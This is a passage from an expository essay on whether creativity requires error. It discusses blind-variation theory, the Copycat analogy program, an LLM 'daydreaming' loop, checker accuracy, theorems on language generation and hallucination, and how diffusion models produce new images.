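The number of wrong guesses then depends on the searcher's odds of guessing right. In Simonton's example, James Watson was fitting together the four bases of DNA and had four possible pairings to test, one of which had to work. He had a one in four chance of trying the right one first. Simonton adds that Watson did not use Chargaff's rules, under which certain bases occur in equal amounts. With them, his search would have relied far less on guessing.

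With 1,000 candidates, one right answer and no guidance, a searcher's first guess is wrong 99.9% of the time. If guidance makes the first guess right 90% of the time, the searcher may well make no mistake on any one problem. The general argument then shows only that some guesses may fail, not that most will. Over many problems, some almost certainly will. The chance of getting through twenty problems without a wrong first guess is about 12%.

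Simonton's result is also hard to apply to machines because his measure depends on the inventor's thought process, whereas the usual definition of creativity requires only that the product be new and valuable. He describes two inventors who independently arrived at the Pelton water wheel. One adapted it from an earlier invention. The other discovered it by accident, was surprised, and patented it. Simonton gives the second inventor more credit for creativity, although the wheels were identical. A machine that went straight to a proof nobody had ever seen would score zero on his scale if it was certain to produce that proof and knew that the proof would work, even though most people would call the proof a creative achievement.

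Stein and Lipton defend Campbell by accepting that rules of thumb guide our guesses, but arguing that people mostly got those rules from earlier rounds of blind trial and error. They compare the rules to the half-wing of a bird's ancestor, which may have been useful for trapping insects long before flight was possible. On this view, the errors were made in the past, so a machine that learns from human writing inherits the results of many wrong guesses without having to repeat them. It needs new wrong guesses only where the inherited guidance runs out. *The trial-and-error method* argues that even in biology, the success of Darwin's theory shows that blind variation is enough for evolution, not that it is necessary.

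### Searching without chance or association

The argument so far concerns ignorance. It doesn't follow that a searcher needs randomness or loose association, and simple programs can do without both.

Cziko imagines a thief trying to find the four-digit PIN for a stolen bank card. If the bank allowed unlimited attempts, he could try the numbers in order from 0000 to 9999. Each failure rules out only the number he tried. He would make about 5,000 wrong guesses on average, without choosing any of them by chance or association.

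A program that proves theorems can guess wrongly without ever writing down a falsehood. Suppose it has to solve *x*² − 6*x* + 5 = 0 using only mathematically valid steps. It can subtract 5 from both sides and factor the left side to get *x*(*x* − 6) = −5. Factoring is valid here, and is a wrong guess only because it doesn't help find *x*. If the program goes back to *x*² − 6*x* = −5 and adds 9 to both sides, it gets (*x* − 3)² = 4, so *x* is 1 or 5.

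Campbell discussed a real program of this kind, the Logic Theorist, which Herbert Simon and his colleagues wrote in the 1950s. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes his account of one of its rules of thumb. The program kept any step that made a formula more similar to the one to be proved, and dropped steps that made it less similar. This saved much searching, but the program missed proofs that first have to move away from the goal. Bruce Neilson thinks Campbell called such a program blind because its rules of thumb can fail, while the post argues that he meant only the search among the possibilities the rules leave open. On either reading, a bad rule of thumb can make the program miss a proof but can't make it accept an invalid one, since every step still has to be valid.

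The search doesn't need chance either. Programs that seem to behave randomly usually use a pseudo-random generator, a fixed formula whose results look haphazard. A simple one takes a number from 0 to 15, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, and reaches all sixteen numbers before it repeats. A program that tested candidates in this order would be searching blindly, because the order has nothing to do with the solution, yet it would make the same guesses every time it started from 7.

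Wrong guesses are harder to identify in art than in the thief's search, where the correct number stays the same throughout and every other number is an error. Simonton used Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as a case of blind variation. Gabora (2013) objects that each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next, so one cannot treat the sketches as rival candidates facing a single test. If she is right, a sketch that he abandoned may have been a step towards the painting rather than an error.

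### What association adds

The thief succeeds because there are only 10,000 numbers to try. But there are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of 100 letters, too many for any computer to list in the lifetime of the universe. *The Predictive Creative Mind* cites an argument that completely undirected variation is too inefficient for the large, ill-defined problems that people solve creatively. For such problems, the claim that creative machines need association for speed is somewhat persuasive.

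Associative thinking helps by using resemblance as a clue. Stein and Lipton describe a chemist who tries to explain a compound's behavior by starting with explanations that worked for similar compounds. This saves her time because similar compounds often behave alike, but when they don't, she guesses wrong. Popper's puppies took the same risk when they ran from the paper.

There are other ways to narrow a search. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser can keep adding more until the yield starts to fall, a method known as hill-climbing. Cziko notes that hill-climbing can get stuck. If a low dose of a drug lowers blood pressure a little, a high dose lowers it a lot and medium doses do almost nothing, a doctor who adjusts the dose in small steps may never find the high one. She has to jump to a quite different dose to find it. Simonton lists nineteen processes that researchers have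 credited with creative ideas, including remote association, systematic search and tinkering. He thinks each works only some of the time. He likens this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

Association can bring in knowledge from other problems, which simple hill-climbing can't do. For example, a farmer who has never grown a crop before can guess the right amount of fertiliser from a similar crop. For a related reason, Bown rates GPT-4 above most earlier idea-generating programs: it takes account of context and can combine several constraints at once. In the terms used here, its associations make it more sighted.

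Things always resemble each other in some particular respect. Popper observed that what counts as a repetition for a person may not count as one for a spider. He had no doubt that engineers could build a machine that learned laws from repeated sequences of coloured counters. But its makers would first have to decide which things it should treat as alike, and that would solve much of the problem for it. A machine that associates well needs some way to work out which resemblances are relevant.

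### Copycat

In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat, a program that tries to do this in a domain limited to strings of letters. In a typical puzzle, from Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the task is to change *ijk* in the analogous way. Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer *ijl*. Somers (2009), in *Metacat*, remarks that *ijd* hardly occurs to anyone. But the rule "change the last letter to *d*" also fits the example, so the example alone can't determine which rule is right.

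Copycat's method is easier to see on a harder puzzle, where *abc* again changes to *abd* and the program has to change *ppqqrr* in the same way.

1. Copycat starts with the strings and a network of concepts such as "letter", "group", "rightmost" and "successor". Links in the network record how easily one concept can stand in for another.
2. Small pieces of code look for relations between letters. Copycat picks which piece to run next by a weighted lottery that favours the more urgent ones. One piece may notice that *b* follows *a*, and another that the two *p*s are the same.
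3. Other pieces build larger structures from these relations. They may treat *pp*, *qq* and *rr* as three groups, and then notice that the groups follow one another in the alphabet as *a*, *b* and *c* do. Structures compete, and the program can break one up to make room for a better one.
4. Copycat describes the original change, for instance as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor".
5. It matches parts of *abc* to parts of *ppqqrr*. If it matches *c* to the group *rr*, the concept "letter" slips to "group", the rule becomes "replace the rightmost group with its successor", and the answer is *ppqqss*. If it matches *c* to the final *r* alone, it answers *ppqqrs*.

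In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell describe the program's overall behaviour as a statistical consequence of many small actions, which are regulated by a single number called the temperature. Mitchell and Hofstadter explain in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* that the temperature measures how well the program has organised its view of the puzzle and controls how randomly the program acts. When that view is poorly organised, the temperature is high and Copycat tries many different things. As the view becomes better organised, the temperature falls and Copycat increasingly sticks to what looks promising. In a language model, by contrast, a person usually sets the temperature in advance.

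In a sample of ten runs, a later version of the program answered *ppqqss* six times and *ppqqrs* four times. The average final temperature was lower for the *ppqqss* runs, which means that the program had found a more orderly reading of the puzzle.

Copycat therefore has fallible association built in and constantly makes wrong guesses on the way to an answer, but it is less clear that those guesses are necessary. An ordinary computer could quickly list all of the roughly 309 million six-letter strings. The list would be useless without a way to tell that *ppqqss* is a better answer than *ppqqrd*, and Copycat's associations are valuable mainly because they help it make such judgments.

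### A daydreaming loop

Gwern's proposal for language models separates generating ideas from judging them. *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) starts from the premise that these models know an enormous amount but have still not produced a genuine breakthrough. That premise is now out of date, since AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but the design doesn't depend on it. Gwern suggests that people owe some of their insights to what the brain does when idle, and that a program could imitate this.

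The program draws two items at random from a store of facts and ideas. It prompts a language model to find a connection that isn't obvious, such as a shared problem or an abstract analogy. It then prompts a model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program saves the high-scoring ideas and discards the rest. Saved ideas go back into the store, so later rounds can combine them with others to form combinations of three or more items.

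A store of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them will be worthless. Gwern roughly guesses, based on people, that the daydreaming might take 20 times as much computation as the ordinary work. He offers this as an upper bound but also mentions a factor of around a hundred, so the figure is very loose. He doubts that sampling only related ideas would reduce this much, because the most valuable links may be between the most distant ideas. Gough found that the rarest word associations did not go with higher creativity ratings, which is slight evidence against the idea that the most distant links are the most valuable.

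The loop depends on checking being easier than generating. Gwern's example is that it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one. Factoring is a clearer example, since multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm that the product is 8,051 takes less work than finding those two factors from 8,051 alone. Checking can also be harder than generating. Fermat stated his last theorem in the margin of a book, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

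Puns are a favorable case for the critic, because a pun that amuses people has succeeded. But a scientific hypothesis can score ten out of ten for novelty, coherence and usefulness and still be false. Gwern himself raises a related worry, that the search may find ideas the critic scores too highly, and asks whether something more reliable should review ideas before the program saves them.

### How good the checker has to be

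When good candidates are rare, even a checker that seems accurate can accept mostly bad ones. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and a checker passes 95% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones. Out of a million candidates, it passes 950 of the 1,000 good ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 bad ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 accepted candidates are good.

In general, if a fraction *g* of the candidates is good, and the checker passes a fraction *a* of the good ones and *b* of the bad ones, the share of accepted candidates that are good is

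*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

When good ideas are rare, the results depend almost entirely on *b*. The table shows the results for a million candidates, with a checker that passes 95% of the good ones on each check.

| Good candidates | Bad candidates that pass | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Share of accepted that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
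| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 950 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 at each of two independent checks | about 900 | about 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

In the first two rows, the generator makes 999 wrong guesses for every good one, yet the system's output is mostly bad in the first row and almost all good in the second. The checker in the last row is no better than in the first, but it has fewer bad candidates to let through because the generator is more sighted.

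Two independent checks do nearly as well as that better generator. But independence is hard to get if the same language model performs both checks, or if it also generated the idea, because whatever made a false idea seem plausible the first time may do so again. In the extreme case, the second check passes everything the first one passed, and the share stays at 9%.

The errors would also compound in the daydreaming loop. If the program used the first checker and later drew two of its own saved ideas, the chance that both were good would be less than 1%.

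How close a checker can get to one in a million depends on the subject. A program that checks every step of a formal proof can come very close, but a single experiment usually can't. If an experiment passed 5% of useless drugs and 95% of good ones, and one drug in 1,000 was good, only about 2% of the drugs that passed would work. Researchers can repeat the experiment, which takes more time and money, but no number of successful tests can prove a general law.

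## Theorems on errors and breadth in language generation

Since 2023, computer scientists have proved a series of theorems about learners that see only correct examples and have to produce new correct ones. Unlike a searcher who can test guesses with a proof checker or an experiment, these learners never find out whether a guess was right. The theorems specify when such a learner must make errors and what it gives up by avoiding them.

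### A game against an adversary

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models language generation as a game between a learner and an adversary. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences, all valid proofs or all even numbers. The learner starts with a list of possible languages, which may be infinitely long. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner must output one of its own, which is valid if it belongs to the target and the adversary has not yet revealed it. Nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are valid. The learner wins if all its outputs are valid from some step onwards, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan call generating in the limit.

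In 1967 Mark Gold studied a harder version, in which the learner must name the target. He proved that no learner can do this in general, even for quite simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can win their generation game for every list of languages, even though generating looks about as hard as naming the target.

Their example with two languages suggests why. Suppose the target is either the set of all strings or the set of strings of even length, and every string so far has had even length. The learner can't tell which language is the target, because a string of odd length may come next. But it can output strings of even length forever, and they will be valid in either language.

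*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the general method. At each step, the learner discards every language that is missing a revealed string. It builds a chain from the rest, with each language contained in the one before, and outputs a new string from far along the chain. After enough steps, the chain includes the target language, so every language further along contains only strings from the target, although the learner never finds out that it has reached this point.

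The method has the learner generate strings from smaller and smaller languages. Early on, these languages are too large and the learner outputs invalid strings, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Later, it may draw on only a thin part of the target language. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model keeps producing the same few kinds of output.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how small that part can be. The learner knows only that the target is a set of whole numbers containing 2, 4, 8, 16 and all higher powers of two. The target may also contain any combination of other numbers. A cautious learner can name powers of two forever without error. But if the target contains every whole number, this learner covers at most 9 of the first 1,000 numbers and 19 of the first million, and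 its share keeps falling towards zero. To cover more, it would have to guess at a number such as 7, and seeing 3, 5 and 6 gives it no evidence about 7.

So a machine can produce endless new and valid strings while making few errors or none. It pays in breadth.

### Why validity conflicts with full breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a learner could have both consistency and breadth. In their version, the examples are drawn at random from the target rather than chosen by an adversary. A learner is consistent if the chance that it can output anything invalid falls to zero as the examples accumulate. It has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen valid string rises to one.

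An example with integers, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan use for another purpose, shows the difficulty. Suppose the target is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards, and the lowest number the learner has seen is −50. If the learner outputs nothing below −50 and the target is all the integers, it misses infinitely many valid numbers. If it goes lower and the target starts at −50, it outputs invalid ones. More examples don't solve this, because once −51 appears, the learner has the same problem with −52.

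Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for any list of languages on which no learner could win Gold's naming game, no learner from a large class can be both consistent and broad. They did so by showing that a perfect generator would make naming possible. If its possible outputs matched the target language exactly, one could compare them with each language on the list, string by string, to identify the target. This requires a way to decide whether the generator could ever produce a given string, which they show exists for any system that writes one word or word fragment at a time, including today's language models. Even a learner that may omit a finite number of valid strings fails if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

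The conflict disappears if the learner also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the game with integers, a label marking −51 as invalid would settle where the target starts. For a general list, the learner can always guess the first language consistent with all the labels so far. Each wrong language before the target in the list differs from it on some string, and the label on that string will eventually rule the wrong language out. There are only finitely many such languages, so after a finite time the learner reaches the target and stays there, and it can then produce every valid string and no invalid ones.

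Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback, which includes examples of bad answers. For the thesis that creativity needs error, the result means that missing information, not breadth itself, causes the conflict. But the guarantee assumes that every string eventually gets a correct label, and human raters can label only a tiny fraction of what a model might write.

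### What a vanishing rate of error can buy

Full breadth is a demanding standard, so later work measures partial coverage. Partial coverage is the share of the target's strings, listed in a fixed order such as shortest to longest, that the learner outputs in the long run.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, proved that a learner making only finitely many errors can always cover half of the target if the adversary reveals all of it. For some lists, no learner can do better. This limit has little to do with errors, because the adversary can reveal about every other string before the learner generates it, and revealed strings no longer count as new. If the adversary only ever reveals part of the target, the guarantee falls to half of that part.

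*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows the learner to keep making errors forever, as long as they become rare enough. For example, if the learner errs at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, its error rate approaches zero. It makes 10 errors in the first 1,024 steps (just under 1%) and 20 in the first 1,048,576 (about 0.002%).

Their learner spends most steps on a version of Kleinberg and Wei's method, which eventually outputs only valid strings. On rare exploration steps, it instead goes through a list of all possible strings and outputs the next one that neither player has used. Many of these strings are invalid. But any valid string that the adversary never reveals remains available, so the learner eventually outputs it.

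The revealed share of the target may fluctuate as one goes further along the order. If its long-run low is α and its long-run high is β, Strauss and colleagues guarantee coverage of at least

max(1 − β, α/3).

The term 1 − β comes from exploration, which covers everything the adversary hides, and the other term comes from the safe steps. While the learner explores, the adversary can reveal an extra string. The adversary may therefore take two strings for each safe output, which leaves the learner a third of the revealed part instead of half. One can't add the two terms, because the safe steps might produce only strings that exploration would have reached anyway.

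If the adversary reveals a steady tenth of the target, α and β are both 0.1. A learner that must eventually stop making errors can guarantee only 5% coverage, while the exploring learner guarantees 90%. The table compares the two learners for other shares.

| Share of the target revealed | Guaranteed coverage with finitely many errors | Guaranteed coverage with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% |
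| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 30% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% |

Exploration improves the guarantee only if the adversary reveals less than two-thirds of the target. Strauss and colleagues note that when the adversary reveals everything, tolerating errors can't raise the upper bound above one half.

The jump from 5% to 90% is the best mathematical evidence here that errors can be useful, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the jump could take. If the learner explores only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, it reaches the hundredth string on its exploration list at step 2¹⁰⁰. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. The theorem also allows more frequent exploration. A learner that explores at steps 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on does so 999 times in the first million steps, and its error rate still tends to zero.

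The gain doesn't come from association either, because the learner tries every possibility in order on its exploration steps. It makes errors because it has no way to check which hidden strings are valid. With a checker for the target language, it could output only the valid ones.

Some of the difficulty also comes from the ban on repeating revealed strings. Strauss and colleagues relax it by letting a fixed share of the learner's outputs, say one in a hundred, be repeats. If a tenth of the target is revealed, a learner that eventually stops making errors can then guarantee 10% coverage, and one whose error rate tends to zero can cover the whole target. Even with repeats allowed, a learner must still make some errors to guarantee that it reaches unrevealed strings.

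### Errors that never stop and errors that don't help

Panigrahi and colleagues study the original game, in which the adversary must eventually reveal the whole target. They prove that allowing a learner to make infinitely many errors can let it succeed where it otherwise could not, even if its error rate approaches zero.

Their example resembles a road that forks in two at every junction. The first junction has one string, the second has two, the third has three, and so on. The target consists of all the strings along one endless route. Once the adversary reveals one string from a junction, the learner knows the others there are valid and can safely output them. When the adversary has revealed them all, the learner has to guess which way the route goes next, and the adversary can always make that guess wrong by taking the other road.

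The adversary can therefore force an error at steps 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on. That makes 100 errors in the first 5,050 steps, or 2%, and 1,000 in the first 500,500, or 0.2%. No learner can stop making errors in this game, but a learner's error rate can tend to zero.

The example depends on an uncountable collection of languages, meaning one too large to arrange in a numbered list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers every collection that can be listed. If each language in a collection could be described by a grammar or a computer program, the collection can be listed, because all finite texts can be put in order. So this kind of unavoidable error arises only in collections where nobody could describe most of the languages. The error also depends on the rule that the learner must output something at every step. In the road game, a learner that could pass whenever the adversary finished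 a junction would make no errors.

Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that, for every error rate above zero, some uncountable collection requires exactly that rate. In the worst case, allowing errors does not help the learner. If the target may be any infinite set of whole numbers, the adversary can always reveal a number larger than any named so far, which makes every output of the learner wrong.

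They also return to the powers of two to show that accepting errors does not always increase breadth. The adversary alternates between revealing the next power of two and revealing the smallest other number that neither player has named. If the learner guesses a number such as 7 before the adversary has revealed it, the adversary leaves that number out of the target. Every such guess is wrong, so the learner's coverage stays at zero whatever error rate it accepts.

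Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether errors ever raise coverage in this version of the game. Their result is compatible with that of Strauss and colleagues, whose learner gains by finding strings that the adversary keeps hidden. In Panigrahi and colleagues' game, the adversary can't hide any string forever.

### Calibration and the option of not answering

The game ignores how likely the learner is to produce each string. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a bound that uses these probabilities and so comes closer to real language models. Kalavasis and colleagues summarise it roughly as

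hallucination rate ≥ *R* − *M* − 1/√*n*,

where *R* is the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, *M* measures how badly calibrated the model is, and *n* is the number of training examples.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) explains calibration with the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, calibration in this sense concerns how often the model produces a statement, not how confident the statement sounds.

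Suppose a model learns from 10,000 documents with one fact in each, and 20% of these facts appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate then puts the chance that the next document contains a new fact at about 20%. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be claims that weren't in its training data. The training data doesn't show which of these claims are true. If it never gave someone's birthday, for example, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. So nearly all of that 20% is false. With *M* at zero and 1/√*n* at 0.01, the bound is 19%.

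The argument assumes that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber unseen truths, as they do with birthdays. The bound is then nearly as high as it could be. Kalai and Vempala show this with a simple program that memorises its training facts and makes up the rest at random, at the rate needed for calibration. It hallucinates only slightly more than the bound requires. In trained models, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* found that the strength of the effect varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data, so the formula is a poor guide to the hallucination rate of any particular system.

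A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. One that only repeated its training facts would never hallucinate, but it would assign zero probability to the unseen facts that make up 20% of what people write. In terms of the five kinds of error, it would avoid falsehood by deviating from its training objective.

The bound also applies only to arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, so a model has to learn them from data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year in which *The Shining* came out. Inventing a publication date is not creative. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model can work out a sum or a theorem it has never seen. Whether an old drug works on a new disease is a harder case. The answer follows from the laws of chemistry, but if nobody can do the calculation, a model may be no better able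 to answer than if the fact were arbitrary.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues point out that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program could answer from a database and a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They blame its persistence partly on the way developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

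They propose penalising wrong answers. If a right answer scores one point, a blank scores zero and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by guessing, so it should leave a blank. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

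Turing described the same choice between wrong answers and missing ones to the London Mathematical Society in 1947. Abstaining prevents false assertions, but "I don't know" is not a creative answer to an open problem. A model can instead give a candidate answer with an estimated probability that it is correct.

### From valid strings to creative work

In these theorems, "valid" means only that a string belongs to the target set. If that set is all grammatical English sentences, "the moon is made of cheese" is valid. If it is all true statements, "valid" means true, but the set still includes endless truths of no interest to anyone.

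In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) extend the game by defining a set of valuable mathematical statements within the larger set that a proof checker accepts. An output can then be false, true but trivial, or valuable. To show how easily a machine can produce trivia, they wrote a short script that generated and verified an impressive-looking equation that involves π, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

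A learner that outputs everything a perfect proof checker accepts can cover every valuable statement without asserting anything false. But Li and colleagues prove that the checker doesn't help the learner tell valuable statements from trivial ones, which it has to learn from examples of valuable work. The checker doesn't reduce the number of unavoidable errors, but it makes them trivial statements instead of false ones.

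Li and colleagues also work out how much trivia the learner needs for one family of languages. Suppose the existing literature contains a tenth of all valuable statements. A learner that eventually stops producing trivia can cover at most 5% of the valuable statements. If it keeps producing trivia at a rate that tends to zero, it can cover 95%. They call the stream of trivia a "provable necessity", but only for the difficult family they chose. They also give a more orderly family in which the learner needs no trivia.

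This result comes closest to the usual definition of creativity, because it requires outputs to be both new and valuable. But it treats the valuable outputs as a set fixed before the learner starts, which doesn't fit Gabora's view that Picasso's standards changed as he sketched.

Breadth is also a poor stand-in for creativity. A program that prints every even number has complete breadth but no creativity, while a mathematician who publishes one brilliant theorem is creative but covers effectively none of the possible theorems. A narrow generator loses something of value only if some of the valuable outputs lie outside the part it covers.

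### Support for the four versions of the claim

These theorems give little support to the claim that any possible mind must err to create. For every list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner eventually stops making errors and never runs out of new strings. In the road game, no learner can stop making errors, but only because the learner is forced to answer and the game uses a collection that nobody could list.

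The theorems are more favourable to the claim for minds with limited data, because "eventually" can mean after a very large number of examples. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, examine how many examples a learner needs before it is certain to produce only valid strings, given a finite list of possible languages. For regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, the number of examples known to be enough grows extremely fast. With a two-letter alphabet and three languages that each need ten states, it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. For context-free languages, which allow nesting such as brackets within brackets, no program can calculate a sufficient number in every case.

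These figures describe the worst case, and a learner may need far fewer examples. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that when examples come at random, the chance of invalid output can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows, though how soon this happens depends on the target and on how often each string appears. Butoi and Cotterell found that letting the learner ask a limited number of questions about which strings are valid can sometimes cut the required examples exponentially. A learner may well have to err, but this depends on its having little data, no checker and no option to abstain.

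The claim about systems built like today's draws on the results of Kalai and Vempala and of Kalavasis and colleagues. Both describe a model after its initial training, when it has only been trained to match its output to examples of text. Developers then train chatbots further on examples of bad answers and teach them to decline some questions, so neither theorem fully describes the finished product. Researchers have to measure how often such products still hallucinate.

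Strauss and colleagues give a clear proof of the weakest claim, that errors sometimes help. The result holds when most valid strings never appear among the examples. This is also the usual situation in research, where most of what is true has not yet been published.

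## Image generators that produce new images because they miss their training target

Developers train many image generators towards an objective that a network could meet perfectly only by reproducing its training images. Such a generator makes new images because its network misses that objective.

### How a diffusion model works

Diffusion models are a common kind of image generator. During training, a program adds random noise to every pixel of an image, such as a photograph of a face. The noise ranges from a faint speckle to enough to hide the face completely. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in the noisy image. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove it in small steps.

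In doing this, the network learns the score function. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) describes it as the direction in which to move a noisy image to make it more probable. Formally, it is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. The score points opposite to the expected noise, so a network that can estimate one can estimate the other.

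Because the training set is finite, one can write down the perfect score exactly. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, use it to show why a perfect network could only copy. Let *x* be the noisy image, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on the training images, *v* the variance of the noise, and *a* the factor by which the process has dimmed the training images (*a*² = 1 − *v*). The perfect score is

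*s*(*x*) = (1/*v*) Σᵢ *W*ᵢ (*a* *y*ᵢ − *x*).

Each term pulls *x* towards one dimmed training image. The weight *W*ᵢ is the probability that *x* was image *y*ᵢ before noise was added. It is proportional to exp(−|*x* − *a* *y*ᵢ|² / 2*v*), so the closest training images pull hardest.

Suppose the training set is two images of one pixel each, black (−1) and white (+1), and the noisy pixel has the value 0.2. When *v* is 0.5, white has 64% of the weight. If the pixel is still at 0.2 when *v* has fallen to 0.1, white has 98%. The pull brings the pixel closer to white, which increases white's weight further, and the pixel ends up exactly white. In a full-sized picture, with thousands of pixels to compare, one training image gets nearly all the weight much sooner. The random starting noise only determines which training image comes out.

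### A patchwork of training images

Trained networks do produce new images, so they must fail to learn the perfect score. Kamb and Ganguli trace this to two features of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The first is locality, meaning each pixel's output depends only on nearby pixels. The second is equivariance, meaning the network treats all positions alike, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

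They then worked out the best score that a network with both restrictions can achieve. At pixel *p*, it is

*s*ₚ(*x*) = (1/*v*) Σⱼ *W*ⱼ (*a* *c*ⱼ − *x*ₚ).

Here *j* runs over every patch of a given size, from anywhere in any training image, and *c*ⱼ is the patch's central pixel. The weight *W*ⱼ has the same form as before, but it compares the training patch only with the patch of *x* around *p*, so each pixel moves towards the centres of the training patches that most resemble its own surroundings. Distant pixels can move towards different training images, so a shirt may get its collar from one photograph and its sleeve from another.

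A network with equivariance alone could produce only shifted copies of its training images. A network with locality alone could mix patches from different images, but only by keeping each patch in its original position.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. The perfect score would reproduce only these two images. The local score produces images in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. An image of a lone white pixel on a black background doesn't qualify, because eight of the nine pixels in the white pixel's patch are black. Vertical stripes qualify if each is at least two pixels wide. On a 32-by-32 grid whose edges wrap around, about 4.9 million striped images meet this condition, and many other patterns qualify too. Nearly all of these images are new, though few people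 would call them valuable.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel, using 100 images per network. For each set of training images, the table gives the best-fitting network's median *r*², where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training images | Match with the local formula | Match with the perfect score |
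|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 |

This is an unusually precise account of where a network's new output comes from. The formula needs no training, although Kamb and Ganguli had to measure one quantity in the trained networks, the patch size, which shrinks as generation proceeds.

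The pictures were tiny, and the networks were simpler than most commercial ones. Most commercial networks also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. For one network with attention, the match fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect score. That network often seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into a recognisable object, which the theory does not explain.

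### The extension to discrete diffusion

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to models in which each pixel takes one of a fixed number of values, and studied two kinds of noise.

Uniform noise replaces some pixels with random values. The best local prediction again compares the noisy patch with every training patch, dividing a training patch's weight by the same factor for each pixel that differs. If there are *K* possible values and a fraction α of the pixels are not replaced, the factor is 1 + α*K*/(1 − α). With two colours and half the pixels replaced, the factor is 3, so in the black-and-white example a patch with five black pixels and four white ones would make the centre black with a probability of 75%. With one-tenth of the pixels replaced, the factor is 19 and the probability is 95%.

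Trained networks followed this formula closely when patches were small. The network and the formula gave the same most likely value 99.6% of the time on two-colour digits with three-by-three patches, and 82.5% of the time on photographs in eight shades of grey with seven-by-seven patches.

Masked noise hides some pixels and leaves the rest untouched. The best local prediction then uses only training patches that match every visible pixel. If a patch shows both black and white pixels, neither training image in the example matches, so this rule gives no prediction. Trained networks always produce one, so locality and equivariance are not enough to explain what masked models produce.

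Bechara and colleagues suggest that a network can't assign a probability of exactly zero, so it gives some weight to near matches. They modelled this by reusing the formula for uniform noise with a factor fitted to each trained network. On the eight-shade photographs with five-by-five patches, this reduced the average divergence between formula and network from 4.20 to 0.11, where 0 means identical predictions. Because a fitted formula might match almost anything, they also tested it after shuffling the central pixels among the training patches. On digits, shuffling raised the best achievable divergence from 0.016 to 0.31, which suggests that the fitted factor alone doesn't explain the match. They still call this part of the theory a heuristic.

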